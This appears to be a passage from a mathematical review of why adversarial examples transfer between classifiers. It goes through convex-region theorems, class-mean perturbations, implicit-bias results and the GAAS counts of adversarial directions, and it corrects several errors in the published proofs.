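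Theorem 9 is the version for independent training sets. Its assumptions match those of Theorem 7, except that the score gap between $k$ and $l$ replaces the score, and $n$ is now the number of examples of these two classes in each set. The difference of two weight vectors can be twice as long as either one, so the middle term of the bound doubles to $4BR\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 examples of the two classes and ρ = 0.05, the guarantee falls to 7,786 − 400·$BR$ points and reaches zero when $BR$ is about 19.

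The shared direction pushes the score of class $k$ below that of class $l$, but a third class may score higher than either. Both classifiers then misclassify the perturbed input, possibly with different labels.

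## Conditions that force a shared direction in nonlinear models

The training data alone determine a direction, the max-margin normal, that is adversarial at every training point for every linear classifier that separates the data. No result this general holds for neural networks. A linear classifier's score falls at the same rate along a given direction from every input, so a direction that is adversarial at one positive point is adversarial at all of them. This need not hold for a network, because its boundary can curve. Charles and colleagues sketch two models with curved boundaries, where a direction that changes the first model's answer at every positive point changes the second model's answer at none of them. In the same sketch, a direction that is adversarial for one model at one negative point fails for that model at other negative points.

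Nonlinear models also share an adversarial direction under extra assumptions. Charles and colleagues assume that the region a model assigns to one class has a simple shape. Tramèr and colleagues assume that the model's features roughly preserve the direction between the average inputs of the two classes. Under either assumption, an attacker can compute the shared direction from the data without training a model.

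### The way out of a convex region

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Suppose that the points a two-label classifier labels A form a convex region, and that it labels all other points B. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be training points that it correctly labels A and B, and let $v = x_B - x_A$. By Theorem 11 of Charles and colleagues, $v$ is adversarial at every point the classifier labels A, including points outside the training set. The same $v$ works for every classifier that labels those two points correctly and has a convex A region.

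To see why, suppose that some point $x$ in the region could travel along $v$ forever without leaving. Draw the straight line from $x_A$ to the distant point $x + cv$. Both ends are in the region, so by convexity the whole line is. The point a fraction $1/c$ of the way along it is

$$x_A + \frac{1}{c}\,(x + cv - x_A) \;=\; x_B + \frac{x - x_A}{c}.$$

As $c$ grows, the last term goes to zero, so the region contains points arbitrarily close to $x_B$. If the region includes its edge, it contains $x_B$, which contradicts the label B. If the region excludes its edge, it contains a small ball around $x_A$. Applying the same argument to each point of that ball shows that $x_B$ lies strictly inside the region, which again contradicts the label B.

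The proof works if the region includes either all of its boundary or none of it. Charles and colleagues instead require a "continuous" classifier, but a function with only two possible outputs is continuous everywhere only if it is constant. Without the boundary condition, the theorem can fail. For example, the strip of points with height strictly between 0 and 1, together with the single boundary point (0, 0), is convex. If $x_A$ is (0, 0) and $x_B$ is (1, 0), a point at height 1/2 can move along $v$ forever and stay inside.

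Charles and colleagues prove the theorem differently. They write the region as an intersection of half-spaces and claim that a long enough step along $v$ violates all of them. That is too strong, since a point moving horizontally out of a square never crosses the lines through its top and bottom. But the proof needs only one violated half-space, and one always exists. Because $x_B$ lies outside the region, some half-space contains the region but not $x_B$. The linear score that defines this half-space is higher at $x_B$ than at $x_A$, so it rises at a constant rate along $v$, and any point of the region moved far enough in that direction leaves the half-space and therefore the region.

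Theorem 12 relaxes the shape requirement by asking only for a convex set around $x_A$ outside which every input has label B, so the A region may have holes and dents. The theorem as stated omits a necessary condition, that $x_B$ lie outside the convex set. Without this condition, the convex set could be the entire input space, and the theorem would cover a classifier that assigns label B only in a tiny ball around $x_B$. Most points moving along $v$ would miss that ball. With the condition added, the theorem follows from the same ray argument as before.

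### Which networks have a convex region

A two-layer ReLU network with one output computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i u_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where the $u_i$ are the output weights. Charles and colleagues consider networks whose output weights are all nonnegative and which answer +1 when $f(x)$ passes a positive threshold $a$. Each hidden unit's output is zero on one side of a flat surface and rises linearly on the other, so along any line it never exceeds the straight chord between two of its values. Adding such functions with nonnegative weights preserves this property. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

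$$f(tx + (1-t)x') \le t f(x) + (1-t) f(x').$$

If both inputs score at most $a$, so does every point between them. The −1 region is therefore convex, whatever the network's width, which implies Theorem 15: one vector is adversarial for every such network that fits the training set, at every point that the network correctly labels −1. Theorem 10 is a simpler case in which every output weight is 1 and the threshold is zero, so the network outputs −1 only where no hidden unit is active. Theorem 16 covers a different rule, under which the network outputs +1 only when every hidden unit is active. This makes the +1 region convex, so the shared direction applies to positive points.

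Each of these theorems guarantees a shared adversarial direction for only one class. For example, a network with four hidden units can compute $|x_1| + |x_2|$ and answer +1 when the sum is above 1/2. Its −1 region is a diamond around the origin. If $x_A$ is the origin and $x_B$ is (1, 0), every point in the diamond leaves it by moving far enough right. But a positive point at (1, 5) keeps $x_2 = 5$ as it moves left and never enters the diamond, so the reversed direction is not adversarial there.

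The convexity argument extends to deeper ReLU networks if every weight after the first layer is nonnegative, because ReLU is convex and never decreases. Ordinary training puts no such limit on the weights. With a few negative output weights, the −1 region can have dents or split into separate pieces, and the theorem no longer applies. The results therefore cover an unusual family of networks, though some of these networks are very wide and complicated.

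### From networks to linear models and back

Both regions of a linear classifier are half-spaces, which are convex. The vector from a negative to a positive training point is therefore adversarial at every point labelled −1, for all linear separators of the data and all nonnegative-weight networks that fit it (Charles et al., Corollary 17).

The max-margin attack on a linear model need not transfer to a network. Charles and colleagues give an example in their appendix with positive points at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and a negative point at (0, −1). The max-margin boundary is the horizontal axis, so the max-margin attack moves the negative point straight up. The network they print gives (−1, 1) and (0, −1) the same score, 0.25, so it can't classify both correctly, but a simpler network can. Its two hidden units, with output weights of 1, compute $|x_1|$, and it outputs −1 when this is below 1/2.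 It labels all three points correctly, but its −1 region is a vertical strip, so moving the negative point up never changes its label. A different direction fools both models. The vector from the negative point to (1, 1) is (1, 2), and half of it moves the negative point to (0.5, 0), which lies on both boundaries, so any longer step in that direction crosses both.

The example also shows where the linear argument fails. Moving along the max-margin normal leads to a weighted average of the positive examples, here (0, 1), which every linear separator must label positive. But that point lies in the middle of the strip, so the network labels it negative. A direction that ends at an actual positive example avoids this problem because the network must label that example correctly.

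### No limit on the size of the step

Theorem 11 does not bound how far an input must move to change the classifier's answer. From $x_A$, one full step along $v$ always suffices, but that step lands on $x_B$. If the two classes are 3s and 7s, the step replaces a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7, and the classifier should change its answer. The theorem holds for a flawless classifier with a convex region as well as for a fragile one.

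Other points may have to move further than $x_A$ to reach the decision boundary. The theorem covers linear separators, and in the three-point dataset of the previous section, the max-margin direction also runs between two training points of opposite classes. The step needed in that dataset grew without limit as the separator tilted. For images, pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so an image may reach the edge of that range before it reaches the decision boundary.

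### Fifty networks and fifty support vector machines

Charles and colleagues tested transfer on MNIST with 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines. The neural networks all had the architecture of the example network distributed with PyTorch. They trained each model on 10,000 random images from the training set. To attack a model, they took 40 gradient steps of size 0.01 and after each step pulled the image back within the l-infinity budget, which they varied from 0.01 to 0.40 in increments of 0.01. They call this an iterated fast gradient sign method in the preprint and projected gradient ascent in the 2019 conference version.

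They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images for each model and budget. At each budget, this gave 50,000 adversarial examples from the networks and 50,000 from the support vector machines, and they added 50,000 random perturbations. They then plotted every model's accuracy on all three sets, with the average and range for each type of model.

The support vector machines and neural networks both largely withstood random perturbations. Adversarial examples made for one model often fooled others of the same type, even though the models had trained on different samples of the data. Examples from the networks lowered the accuracy of the support vector machines much more than random noise did, though less than examples from other support vector machines. Examples from the support vector machines fooled the networks only slightly more often than random noise did.

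This asymmetry matches Corollary 17 and the strip example, and Charles and colleagues present it as support for the theory. The support is indirect, because trained networks generally have output weights of both signs, which the theorem does not cover, and because the attacks followed each source model's gradient instead of a line between two training points. Distance to the boundary could explain the result more simply. The linear condition for transfer depends on the target's distance to its boundary as well as on alignment, so if the networks' boundaries were further from the images than those of the support vector machines, the networks would resist attacks from any source. Charles and colleagues also remark that models with more capacity seem harder to attack. Their measurements do not distinguish between these explanations, and their accuracy figures include inputs that a model already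 got wrong before the attack.

### The difference between class means

Tramèr and colleagues start from the average input of each class. They take half the difference between the two averages,

$$\delta = \tfrac12\left(\mathbb{E}[x \mid y = +1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y = -1]\right),$$

and shift each input by a step of length ε towards the other class, $r = -\varepsilon\, y\, \delta/\|\delta\|_2$. The attacker needs labelled data but no substitute model.

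Against an accurate linear classifier, the size of step this takes follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ has the right sign on every input. Along δ, an input's distance to the boundary is $|f(x)|\,\|\delta\|_2/(w\cdot\delta)$. The average of $|f(x)|$ is half the average score of the positive inputs minus half the average score of the negative inputs. The constant $b$ cancels, which leaves exactly $w\cdot\delta$. The average distance is therefore

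$$\frac{w\cdot\delta}{w\cdot\delta}\,\|\delta\|_2 = \|\delta\|_2 ,$$

half the distance between the class means, whatever the weights. Tramèr and colleagues prove a version that allows for errors, building on a result by Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard. It adds a term that grows with the classifier's error rate and shrinks with the alignment between its weights and δ.

The calculation also implies a bound that the paper does not mention. For a finite training set with equal weight on the two classes, the distances are never negative and average $\|\delta\|_2$, so no single distance can exceed $2n\|\delta\|_2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples in that point's class. One step size along the class-mean direction therefore fools every linear separator at every training point, a guarantee that the max-margin direction lacks. In the three-point dataset, the separator at 89 degrees requires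 a step of about 6.3 from the point (1, 5) along the class-mean direction, compared with 287 along the max-margin normal, and no separator requires more than 6.4 along the class-mean direction. The bound is loose for large datasets because of the factor $n$, but the average distance stays at half the gap between the means.

### Carrying the shift into a model's features

Nonlinear models need another step. For a model written as $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x) + b$, let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the class means of the features $\phi(x)$. Tramèr and colleagues measure how well the final weights line up with it by

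$$\Delta = \frac{w \cdot \delta_\phi}{\|w\|_2\,\|\delta_\phi\|_2}.$$

Δ is the cosine of an angle, although they call it the angle itself. It is 1 when the weights point along the difference in class means and 0 when the two are perpendicular. They found that every linear or quadratic model without positive alignment had low accuracy at telling 3s from 7s.

A shift of the pixels changes the features in a way that depends on φ. Tramèr and colleagues split the change into a part along $\delta_\phi$ and a part perpendicular to it:

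$$\phi(x + r) - \phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp},$$

where $\delta_\phi^{\perp}$ has the same length as $\delta_\phi$. The quantity $-y\alpha$ measures progress towards the other class, in units of half the distance between the feature means, and β measures sideways movement. For a linear model the features are the pixels themselves, so $-y\alpha$ is $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$ and β is zero. A quadratic model's features are products of pairs of pixels, and a shift $r$ changes the product $x_i x_j$ by $x_i r_j + r_i x_j + r_i r_j$. This depends on the image as well as on the shift, so some sideways movement is to be expected.

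Theorem 2 combines these quantities. If Δ is much larger than the model's error rate and

$$\mathbb{E}[-y\alpha] \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}|\beta| ,$$

then the shifted inputs fool $f$ with nonzero probability. Tramèr and colleagues call φ pseudo-linear in $r$ when the progress is large and the sideways movement small. The 1 on the right comes from the linear calculation, in which the average input has to move one unit of $\delta_\phi$. The second term covers the worst case, where sideways movement pushes the score back towards the correct class.

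The conclusion is weak, since a single misclassified type of input with positive probability would satisfy it. The proof also needs a stricter condition on Δ than the one stated. The error term in the average distance is $4L\max\|\phi(x)\|_2/\Delta$, where $L$ is the error rate, and it is negligible only if it is small compared with $\|\delta_\phi\|_2$. If the longest feature vector is much longer than the gap between the class means, this term can be large even when Δ is many times the error rate.

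### An error in the bound on sideways movement

The factor $(1-\Delta)/\Delta$ rests on a claim that the cosine between the weights and the perpendicular direction is at most $1-\Delta$. By Pythagoras, the squares of a unit vector's components along two perpendicular directions sum to at most 1, so the correct limit is $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$. A unit vector with a component of 0.6 in one direction can have a component of 0.8 in a perpendicular one, where the paper's bound allows only 0.4. The corrected condition is

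$$\mathbb{E}[-y\alpha] \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}|\beta| .$$

At Δ = 0.55, the factor on β rises from 0.82 to 1.52.

The theorem is false with the original factor, as a small example shows. Let the inputs be the numbers 1 (positive) and −1 (negative), equally common, with features (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The weights are (0.6, 0.8) and $b$ is zero, so the scores are 0.6 and −0.6, the error rate is zero and Δ is 0.6. A shift with ε = 0.5 moves the inputs to 0.5 and −0.5. The theorem allows any feature mapping, so let the features there be (−2, 3) and (2, −3). Then $-y\alpha$ and $|\beta|$ are both 3, and the printed condition holds with equality, because $1 + (0.4/0.6)\times 3 = 3$. But the shifted inputs have scores of 1.2 and −1.2, which are further from zero than before, so the model still classifies both correctly. The corrected condition would require $-y\alpha$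 to be at least 5.

The argument still holds with the larger factor. If the average progress outweighs the average correct score and the largest possible sideways push, the average score for the correct class falls to zero or below, so some inputs must reach or cross the boundary, up to an error term that the theorem assumes is negligible.

### Results on digits and Android applications

Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s and 7s with an l2 budget of 4, which is about 0.14 per pixel if the change is spread evenly. Some images gained a faint trace of the other digit, but the correct label stayed obvious. The table gives their results and the printed and corrected factors on β.

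| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images | Δ | Pseudo-linear, according to the paper | Printed factor on β | Corrected factor on β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| Fully connected | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes | 0.47 | 1.08 |
| Convolutional | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No | 0.27 | 0.78 |

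The error in the proof does not affect the accuracies, which were measured directly. One shift, computed without any model, made a linear, a quadratic and a fully connected model each misclassify about half of the images or more. The convolutional network had the highest alignment of the four but was the hardest to fool, misclassifying 24%, because its features did not preserve the direction of the shift well enough. A high Δ alone therefore doesn't make a model vulnerable to the pixel shift.

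The correction could change only the "Yes" entries for the quadratic and fully connected models. Tramèr and colleagues do not report the measured values of α and β, so a reader cannot tell whether these models still pass when the factor is 1.8 or 2.3 times as large. The linear "Yes" stands because β is zero, so the factor has no effect. That entry means only that half the distance between the class means is at most 4. The convolutional "No" also stands, since a model that fails the looser condition fails the stricter one.

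They conclude from the quadratic entry that any accurate pair of linear and quadratic classifiers for this task will exhibit transfer. They reason that α and β depend only on the data and the feature mapping, so one "Yes" applies to every quadratic classifier. But the threshold also depends on Δ, which differs between classifiers. Both versions of the factor grow without limit as Δ approaches zero, so positive alignment alone is not enough. The claim would need a lower limit on Δ for accurate quadratic models, and it would need to be rechecked with the corrected factor. The measured drop from 99.3% to 51% remains good evidence for the one quadratic model they trained.

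Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of all ten digits away from the mean of their own class and towards the mean of another, using the sign of the difference between the means and an l-infinity budget of 0.3. Accuracy fell to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional one. On DREBIN, a set of Android applications, the same shift changed fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features on average. It reduced accuracy from more than 94% on clean data to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a fully connected network. The shift succeeds there even though the average malware feature vector probably doesn't correspond to any working program, and so has less meaning than an average digit.

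### A size limit for trained networks

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that, for a restricted kind of data, a small perturbation fools a trained two-layer ReLU network on every input. Neither Theorem 11 nor Theorem 2 guarantees this. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, trains the network on the logistic or exponential loss. Once training classifies every example correctly, the weights keep growing, but their direction settles. Earlier work had shown that this limiting direction satisfies the first-order optimality conditions (the KKT conditions) for finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

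Their Theorem 4.1 covers every network that meets these conditions, whatever its width or starting weights. The $m$ training inputs all have length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions and are nearly perpendicular to each other, and each class makes up at least a fraction $c$ of them. Then a single vector

$$z = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i , \qquad \|z\|_2 = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2 m}}\right),$$

with η positive, changes the label of every training example when the attacker subtracts it from the positive inputs and adds it to the negative ones. If the classes are balanced, the sum is proportional to the difference between the class means, so this is the perturbation of Tramèr and colleagues. For perpendicular inputs, half the distance between the means is $\sqrt{d/m}$, and the bound on $z$ is a constant multiple of that.

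The optimality conditions explain why one vector works for networks of every width. They make each hidden unit's weight vector a combination of training inputs,

$$w_j = u_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}\, x_i ,$$

where $u_j$ is the unit's output weight, each $\lambda_i$ is nonnegative, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if unit $j$ is active on example $i$ and 0 if it is inactive. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the product $w_j\cdot\sum_i y_i x_i$ is close to $u_j d\sum_i \lambda_i s_{ij}$, which has the same sign as $u_j$. Subtracting $z$ therefore weakens the units that raise the score and strengthens the units that lower it. The output weights can have either sign, unlike in the theorem on convex regions.

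The perturbation can be tiny compared with the distance between inputs. If the inner products stay bounded and $m$ grows in proportion to $d$, then $z$ has bounded length while the inputs lie about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. Vardi and colleagues also construct a network, with one hidden unit for each example, that fits the same data but requires perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The weakness therefore depends on both the data and the training method's preference for small weights.

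The limit on the size of the dataset is severe. The theorem requires

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3\,(\max_{i\ne j}|x_i\cdot x_j| + 1)},$$

which allows 261 examples in 784 dimensions if the inputs are exactly perpendicular and 23 if the largest inner product is 10. Handwritten digits, whose pixel values are never negative and which share much of their inked area, are far from perpendicular. Vardi and colleagues extend the result to larger datasets in which only a limited number of examples lie exactly on the margin. In experiments, they found that the same small perturbation changed the labels of almost all examples even when the dataset was much larger than the input dimension, and that the width of the network did not change the size required.

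*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for a setting that includes nearly perpendicular data. One perturbation, up to sign, works for all inputs and for all two-layer networks that gradient flow might reach, and making the network wider does not prevent this.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies data confined to a linear subspace of the input space and finds that trained networks have large gradients perpendicular to it. One small perturbation in such a direction fools a network on many inputs. This direction cannot come from the difference between the class means, which lies inside the subspace. Gradient steps on the training loss change the hidden weights only within the span of the training inputs, so the perpendicular part keeps its random starting value unless regularisation shrinks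 it. Two networks with independent starting weights would then have unrelated perpendicular gradients, and a perturbation built from one network's gradient would not systematically fool the other. The paper also proves that smaller starting weights or an l2 penalty can make a network more robust in these directions.

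## Counting adversarial directions with gradient-aligned vectors

Each of the theorems above supplies one direction that several models share. Tramèr and colleagues also tried to measure how many separate directions are adversarial at a single input, first for one network and then for two networks at once. The fast gradient method yields only the single best direction, so they looked for sets of perturbations at right angles to each other, each within the budget and able to fool the network alone. Without the right-angle requirement, the count could include any number of slight variations on one perturbation.

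Their most successful method, Gradient Aligned Adversarial Subspace (GAAS), builds many orthogonal vectors that all lean slightly towards the gradient of the loss.

### The angle that a perturbation needs

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the input $x$. To first order, a perturbation $r$ changes the loss by $g\cdot r$. Suppose that the network misclassifies the input once the loss has risen by some amount γ, which stands in for the distance to the decision boundary. GAAS then looks for the largest set of orthogonal perturbations $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with

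$$\|r_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad g\cdot r_i \ge \gamma .$$

Write each perturbation as ε times a unit vector $u_i$. Dividing the second condition by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ turns it into a condition on the cosine between $u_i$ and the gradient:

$$\cos(u_i, g) \;\ge\; \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2}.$$

A step of length ε along the gradient raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, the most that the budget allows. So α is the required rise as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If α is 0.2, a perturbation can be up to 78.5 degrees from the gradient and still raise the loss enough. If α is above 1, no perturbation within the budget works, at least to first order.

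### How many orthogonal vectors fit

Lemma 1 of the paper answers the remaining question. In $d$ dimensions, the largest number of orthogonal vectors of length at most 1 that each have a dot product of at least $\alpha\|g\|_2$ with $g$ is

$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\; d\right\}.$$

For α = 0.2 this gives 25.

No larger set exists. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squares of a vector's components along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length, so $\sum_i (g\cdot u_i)^2 \le \|g\|_2^2$. Each of the $k$ terms is at least $\alpha^2\|g\|_2^2$, so $k\alpha^2$ cannot exceed 1. Using vectors shorter than 1 doesn't help, because shortening a vector lowers its dot product with the gradient.

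To show that a set of this size exists, Tramèr and colleagues construct one. Let $z$ be the vector whose first $k$ coordinates are $1/\sqrt k$ and whose other coordinates are zero. It has length 1 and makes the same angle, with cosine $1/\sqrt k$, with each of the first $k$ coordinate axes $e_1,\dots,e_k$. Now choose a rotation $Q$ that turns the gradient onto $z$, so that $Qg = \|g\|_2\, z$. They build it from two simpler rotations, one that turns $g$ onto the first axis and one that turns the first axis onto $z$. Undoing $Q$ carries the first $k$ axes to the vectors $u_i = Q^\top e_i$. Rotations preserve angles, so these vectors are still perpendicular to each other, and

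$$g\cdot u_i = (Qg)\cdot e_i = \|g\|_2\, z\cdot e_i = \frac{\|g\|_2}{\sqrt k} \;\ge\; \alpha\|g\|_2 .$$

The vectors $u_i$ are arranged like the edges that meet at one corner of a cube, with the gradient pointing along the cube's long diagonal. In three dimensions, each edge makes an angle of 54.7 degrees with the diagonal. The vectors sum to $\sqrt k$ times the unit gradient, so the gradient lies in their span. The set is not unique, because rotating it around the gradient changes none of the cosines.

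As $k$ grows, each vector must make a larger angle with the gradient. The table shows how far a perturbation of length 5 moves along the gradient and perpendicular to it.

| Number of orthogonal vectors | Angle with the gradient | Movement along the gradient | Movement sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 5.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 60.0° | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| 25 | 78.5° | 1.00 | 4.90 |
| 44 | 81.3° | 0.75 | 4.94 |
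| 200 | 85.9° | 0.35 | 4.99 |

### A misprint in the formula for α

The paper prints α as $\varepsilon\|g\|_2/\gamma$, the reciprocal of the correct value, $\gamma/(\varepsilon\|g\|_2)$. The error appears in both the PDF and web versions, so file conversion did not cause it. The printed value is at least 1 whenever an attack is possible, but the lemma needs a number between 0 and 1. The informal summary in the next sentence repeats the mistake, with the number of directions growing in proportion to γ and shrinking as the budget ε grows. With the correct α, the number is about $(\varepsilon\|g\|_2/\gamma)^2$, so doubling the budget quadruples it and doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a follow-up by Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, gives the correct bound, $g\cdot r_i \ge \varepsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt k$.

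The misprint probably did not affect the measured counts. The value of γ at which a network changes its prediction is usually unknown, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values at each input and kept the set that contained the most successful perturbations. γ only determines how many vectors GAAS builds, so a wide enough range of values covers the same set sizes with either formula.

### Counts on MNIST

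The first experiment used two fully connected networks on MNIST and an l2 budget of 5. The target had four hidden layers of 300 units, and the source was a two-layer variant of it. GAAS produced an average of 44.28 successful orthogonal perturbations per input on the source, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable inputs. Of the 44.28, an average of 24.87 also fooled the target, which appears in the paper's abstract as about 25 dimensions. In a second experiment with two convolutional networks, GAAS produced an average of 15.18 perturbations on the source, of which 2.24 transferred.

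To get these counts, Tramèr and colleagues used the linear approximation only to propose candidate perturbations, then tested each one on the real network. Each vector in a set of 44 moves the input 0.75 along the gradient and 4.94 sideways, so if the boundary bent sharply away from the input, most of these perturbations would miss it. Their success shows that the boundary stays fairly flat far from the point where the gradient crosses it. The paper takes this as further evidence that neural networks behave too linearly.

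The directions GAAS finds transfer much less often than a single gradient-aligned step. For the fully connected pair, 56% of the directions transfer, against 94% for the single step, and for the convolutional pair, 15% transfer, against 69%. At least part of the gap arises because GAAS favours large sets, and in the largest sets each perturbation only just crosses the source model's decision boundary. Such perturbations are close to minimal attacks, which transfer less well than attacks that go further past the boundary.

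For the same reason, the count of transferring directions can understate how much two models share. Suppose two linear models have parallel boundaries, at distances of 0.75 and 0.85 from the input. With a budget of 5, GAAS builds 44 vectors for the model with the nearer boundary. Each vector advances 0.754 toward the boundaries and falls short of the second, so the count is zero. If the attacker had built only 34 vectors, each would have advanced 0.857, and all 34 would have fooled both models.

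### Other ways of searching

Tramèr and colleagues tried three other search methods, and the results help to explain what GAAS counts.

| Models | Method | Successful directions on the source | Of these, also successful on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Second-order search | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Convex optimisation | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | GAAS | 44.28 | 24.87 |
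| Convolutional, MNIST | GAAS | 15.18 | 2.24 |
| Fully connected, DREBIN | Grouped feature flips | 42 | 22 |

The second-order search adds a curvature term to the linear estimate of the loss and finds the perturbation that maximises the total. It then repeats the search among the perturbations perpendicular to that one. A ReLU network has no curvature inside its linear pieces, so the search used a source network with hyperbolic tangents, which are smooth, in place of ReLU units. Even then the curvature was small. The best perturbation pointed almost exactly along the gradient, and the best one perpendicular to the gradient did not fool the network.

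The convex optimisation attack described earlier stays inside the source network's exactly linear region. Bastani and colleagues devised it, and Tramèr and colleagues extended it by requiring each new perturbation to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, continuing until no solution remained. The extended attack found 2.58 directions on average and 47 at the most vulnerable input. For 70% of the inputs, none of the successful perturbations fooled the target. The method also depends heavily on the network. On the deeper fully connected network, it found no adversarial example for any tested input within the same budget, although the fast gradient sign method always succeeded.

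The network is linear in the space spanned by the convex-optimisation solutions, so the constraints describe a convex set and every weighted average of the solutions is adversarial. The paper also concludes from this linearity that every perturbation of length ε in the space is adversarial. That is too strong, because the space contains the exact opposite of each solution, which moves the scores the wrong way.

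The third method suits DREBIN's yes-or-no features. It scores each feature by how strongly it influences the output, as in the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack. It then sorts the most influential features into groups of at most 10 with roughly equal total scores, and flips one group at a time. The groups are orthogonal because they share no features. At least one group fooled the source for 89% of the inputs. On average, 42 groups succeeded, and 22 of those transferred. This count has a more concrete meaning than the one for images, because a defender who protects the features in one group still leaves the attacker dozens of other groups.

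### What the count measures at a flat boundary

GAAS and the second-order search disagree by a factor of 44 about similar networks. A single flat boundary is enough to produce both answers.

Take a linear classifier whose boundary lies at distance $m$ from the input. As in the condition for transfer between linear models, a perturbation of length ε reaches the boundary when its cosine with the shortest path is at least $m/\varepsilon$. By Lemma 1, the number of orthogonal perturbations that reach the boundary is

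$$\left\lfloor \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{2} \right\rfloor ,$$

as long as this does not exceed the number of input dimensions. With $m$ = 1 and ε = 5 the count is already 25, although only one direction matters to the model. Each of the 25 vectors succeeds because a fifth of its length points along the weight vector, and the other movement has no effect on the score. The second-order search takes the whole weight direction at its first step, so nothing useful is left for a second.

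| Distance to the flat boundary | GAAS count at budget 5 | GAAS count at budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 44 | 11 |
| 1 | 25 | 6 |
| 1.64 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |

If the decision boundaries were flat, the average of 44.28 adversarial directions on the fully connected source would correspond to a boundary at distance 0.75, and the convolutional network's average of 15.18 to one at 1.28. The convolutional source may therefore have fewer adversarial directions simply because its boundary is further from the data.

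Tramèr and colleagues elsewhere measured an average distance of 1.64 along the adversarial direction for an undefended fully connected network. A flat boundary at that distance gives only 9 directions, far below 44. But the count depends on the inverse square of the distance, so inputs near the boundary dominate the average count. If half of the inputs lay at distance 0.5 and half at 2.78, the mean distance would be 1.64 and the mean count 51.5. A boundary that curves towards the input could also raise the count, and the two measurements may not concern the same network. The flat-boundary formula therefore explains the size of the count, but this doesn't establish that the boundaries are exactly flat.

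Other work supports the view that one direction can account for many adversarial directions. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) points out that moving an input perpendicular to the gradient brings it no closer to the boundary, which is exact for a linear classifier and true to first order for a network. It also shows that the projection of the gradient onto a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional input space typically has about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the gradient's length. For a linear model with 784 input dimensions and a boundary at distance 1, a random subspace of about 32 dimensions is therefore enough for an attack with perturbations of length up to 5. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) finds that when attacks on trained networks are confined to a subspace, their success follows the pattern that such a linear model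 predicts.

High counts on two models do not guarantee transfer between them. Suppose two linear models have perpendicular weight vectors, and the input is at distance 1 from both boundaries. At a budget of 5, GAAS finds 25 adversarial directions for each model. But if the rotation is chosen at random in 784 dimensions, each vector built for one model typically moves the input only about 0.18 towards or away from the other model's boundary, so almost none transfer. A perturbation that fools both models still exists, but an attacker who sees only one model cannot find it. The number of vectors that transfer is therefore mainly evidence about how well the two networks' gradients agree.

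### Sampling from the span

Tramèr and colleagues supported the idea of a 44-dimensional region with a second test, in which they drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by the GAAS vectors. For the fully connected pair, these perturbations fooled the source model in 99% of cases and the target model in 89%. For the convolutional pair, the rates were 80% and 63%. They concluded that the vectors span a dense subspace of adversarial inputs.

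A subspace contains the opposite of every vector in it. To first order, if $r$ raises the loss, $-r$ lowers it by the same amount, so at most half of the vectors in any subspace can fool a linear model, however large the budget. When GAAS has built the largest possible set of $k$ directions, a unit vector in their span needs a cosine of at least $1/\sqrt k$ with the gradient to succeed. For a random unit vector in the span, this cosine has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt k$. The vector must therefore be at least one standard deviation above average, which happens about 16% of the time, whether $k$ is 25 or 44.

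The gap between 16% and 99% is too large to blame on a slightly curved boundary. The paper gives no sampling rule beyond "randomly sampling a perturbation in the spanned space", but one simple rule would explain the result. Suppose that the samples were combinations of the GAAS vectors with only nonnegative weights $c_i$, rescaled to length 5. The cosine of such a combination with the gradient is

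$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt k},$$

because the sum of nonnegative numbers is never smaller than the square root of the sum of their squares. Every nonnegative combination thus does at least as well as a single GAAS vector, and under the linear approximation all of them succeed.

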